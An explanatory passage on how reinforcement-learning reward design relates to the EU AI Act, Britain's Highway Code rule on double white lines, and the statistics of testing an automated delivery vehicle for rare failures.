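The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly by their use and does not exempt reinforcement learning. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. They must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and explain in their documentation "what the system is designed to optimise for". A reward function would help providers write that explanation, but it does not give them the thresholds they need for testing.

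The Act permits learning after deployment, but providers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Changes do not require a new assessment if the provider defined them in advance and included them in the original assessment. The United States takes a similar approach to medical devices.

Most of the high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

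| System | How the requirements apply | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power supply | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through new requirements in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft and road vehicles | Through sector rules that must take them into account | When the EU adopts those rules |

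The amending regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for purposes such as "performance optimisation" or convenience do not have a safety function. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) adds that this exclusion applies only if a failure of the system would not create health or safety risks. A learned controller that saves energy behind independent safety limits might therefore fall outside the high-risk category. If the same controller also relied on its reward to keep the equipment safe, it would be much more likely to be classified as high-risk.

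### A traffic law without a price

Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code forbids drivers to cross double white lines when the line nearer to them is solid, except to enter a side road or premises when it is safe. If the road is clear, they may also cross where necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 miles per hour or less.

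Suppose the delivery vehicle is stuck behind either a tractor going 15 miles per hour or a cyclist going 9. In either case, overtaking would save a minute, worth 600 points.

| Vehicle ahead | Law | Penalty of 20 for crossing | Penalty of 5,000 for crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tractor | Stay behind | Cross | Stay behind |
| Cyclist | May cross if the road is clear | Cross | Stay behind |

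No single penalty for crossing can give the right answer in both cases, because the penalty and the benefit are the same in each. The designer has to define a term that counts only unlawful crossings, for example by writing the rule in temporal logic. Even then, a 20-point penalty would not keep the vehicle behind the tractor, although the law does not let a driver justify the crossing by the time it saved.

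A large enough penalty for unlawful crossings would solve this, because the vehicle can always stay behind the tractor. The company would still have to show that the trained vehicle obeys the rule. An assessor would check that by counting unlawful crossings, whatever the penalty was.

A British driver who crosses the line unlawfully typically pays £100 and receives three penalty points. Twelve points within three years normally lead to disqualification, so drivers cannot treat the £100 as a price for crossing the line whenever they like.

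The law also accepts some risk from automated vehicles. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels legally if it has an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Like the delivery company's 1% rule for leaving the lane, this limits how often violations may happen, and the limit does not rise if the service is faster.

### Testing the finished policy

An assessor could also ignore the reward, freeze the trained network and test it like any other product. Driving examiners test people in much the same way, and they cannot trace a driver's brain to requirements either. If the vehicle stops at every sign, it hardly matters whether the training penalty for failing to stop was 50 points or 5,000.

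For frequent events, this is a good answer. A few hundred trips would show fairly accurately how much time the vehicle spends outside its lane. Rare events are much harder to test. If fatal crashes occur at random at a rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of driving D kilometres without one is e^(−λD). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the company needs a failure-free distance for which this probability is at most 5%:

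D ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The test therefore has to cover about three times the average distance between failures that the company wants to rule out. Human drivers in the United States travel roughly 130 million kilometres per road death, so a limit of one death per 100 million kilometres would be slightly more lenient than the human average. The other limits in the table are invented, and the last column assumes 100 test vehicles driving day and night at 40 kilometres per hour.

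| Limit to demonstrate | Failure-free distance | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One minor collision per 100,000 km | 300,000 km | 3 days |
| One injury per 10 million km | 30 million km | 10 months |
| One death per 100 million km | 300 million km | 8.6 years |

A safe vehicle may well fail this test. A vehicle with half the permitted death rate has only a 22% chance of covering 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash. After one such crash, the company would have to drive about 474 million kilometres in total to reach the same confidence. If engineers change the reward and retrain the network, they have to start again unless they can show that the old results still apply.

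In aviation, testing alone cannot practically show that the worst failures are rare enough. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a large airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this in flight tests would take three billion hours, or 342 years with 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop. This is one reason aviation standards cover how engineers develop software as well as how it performs.

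Testers can drive fewer kilometres by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose that fatal crashes happened only when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked van, and that a pedestrian did so once every 10,000 kilometres. One death per 100 million kilometres would then equal one per 10,000 such encounters, and 30,000 encounters without a death would be enough. A simulator could run them quickly. But the calculation assumes that the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones and that no fatal crash begins in any other way. A shield with a verified stopping rule can further reduce the amount of testing needed, within the limits of its sensors and model.

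The reward helps assessors choose which situations to test. The delivery vehicle's first reward is higher for running a stop sign than for stopping if a full stop would delay the vehicle by more than five seconds. Testers who know this can start with junctions where the road is clear and the vehicle has a long way to accelerate afterwards, instead of waiting for random trips to include them.
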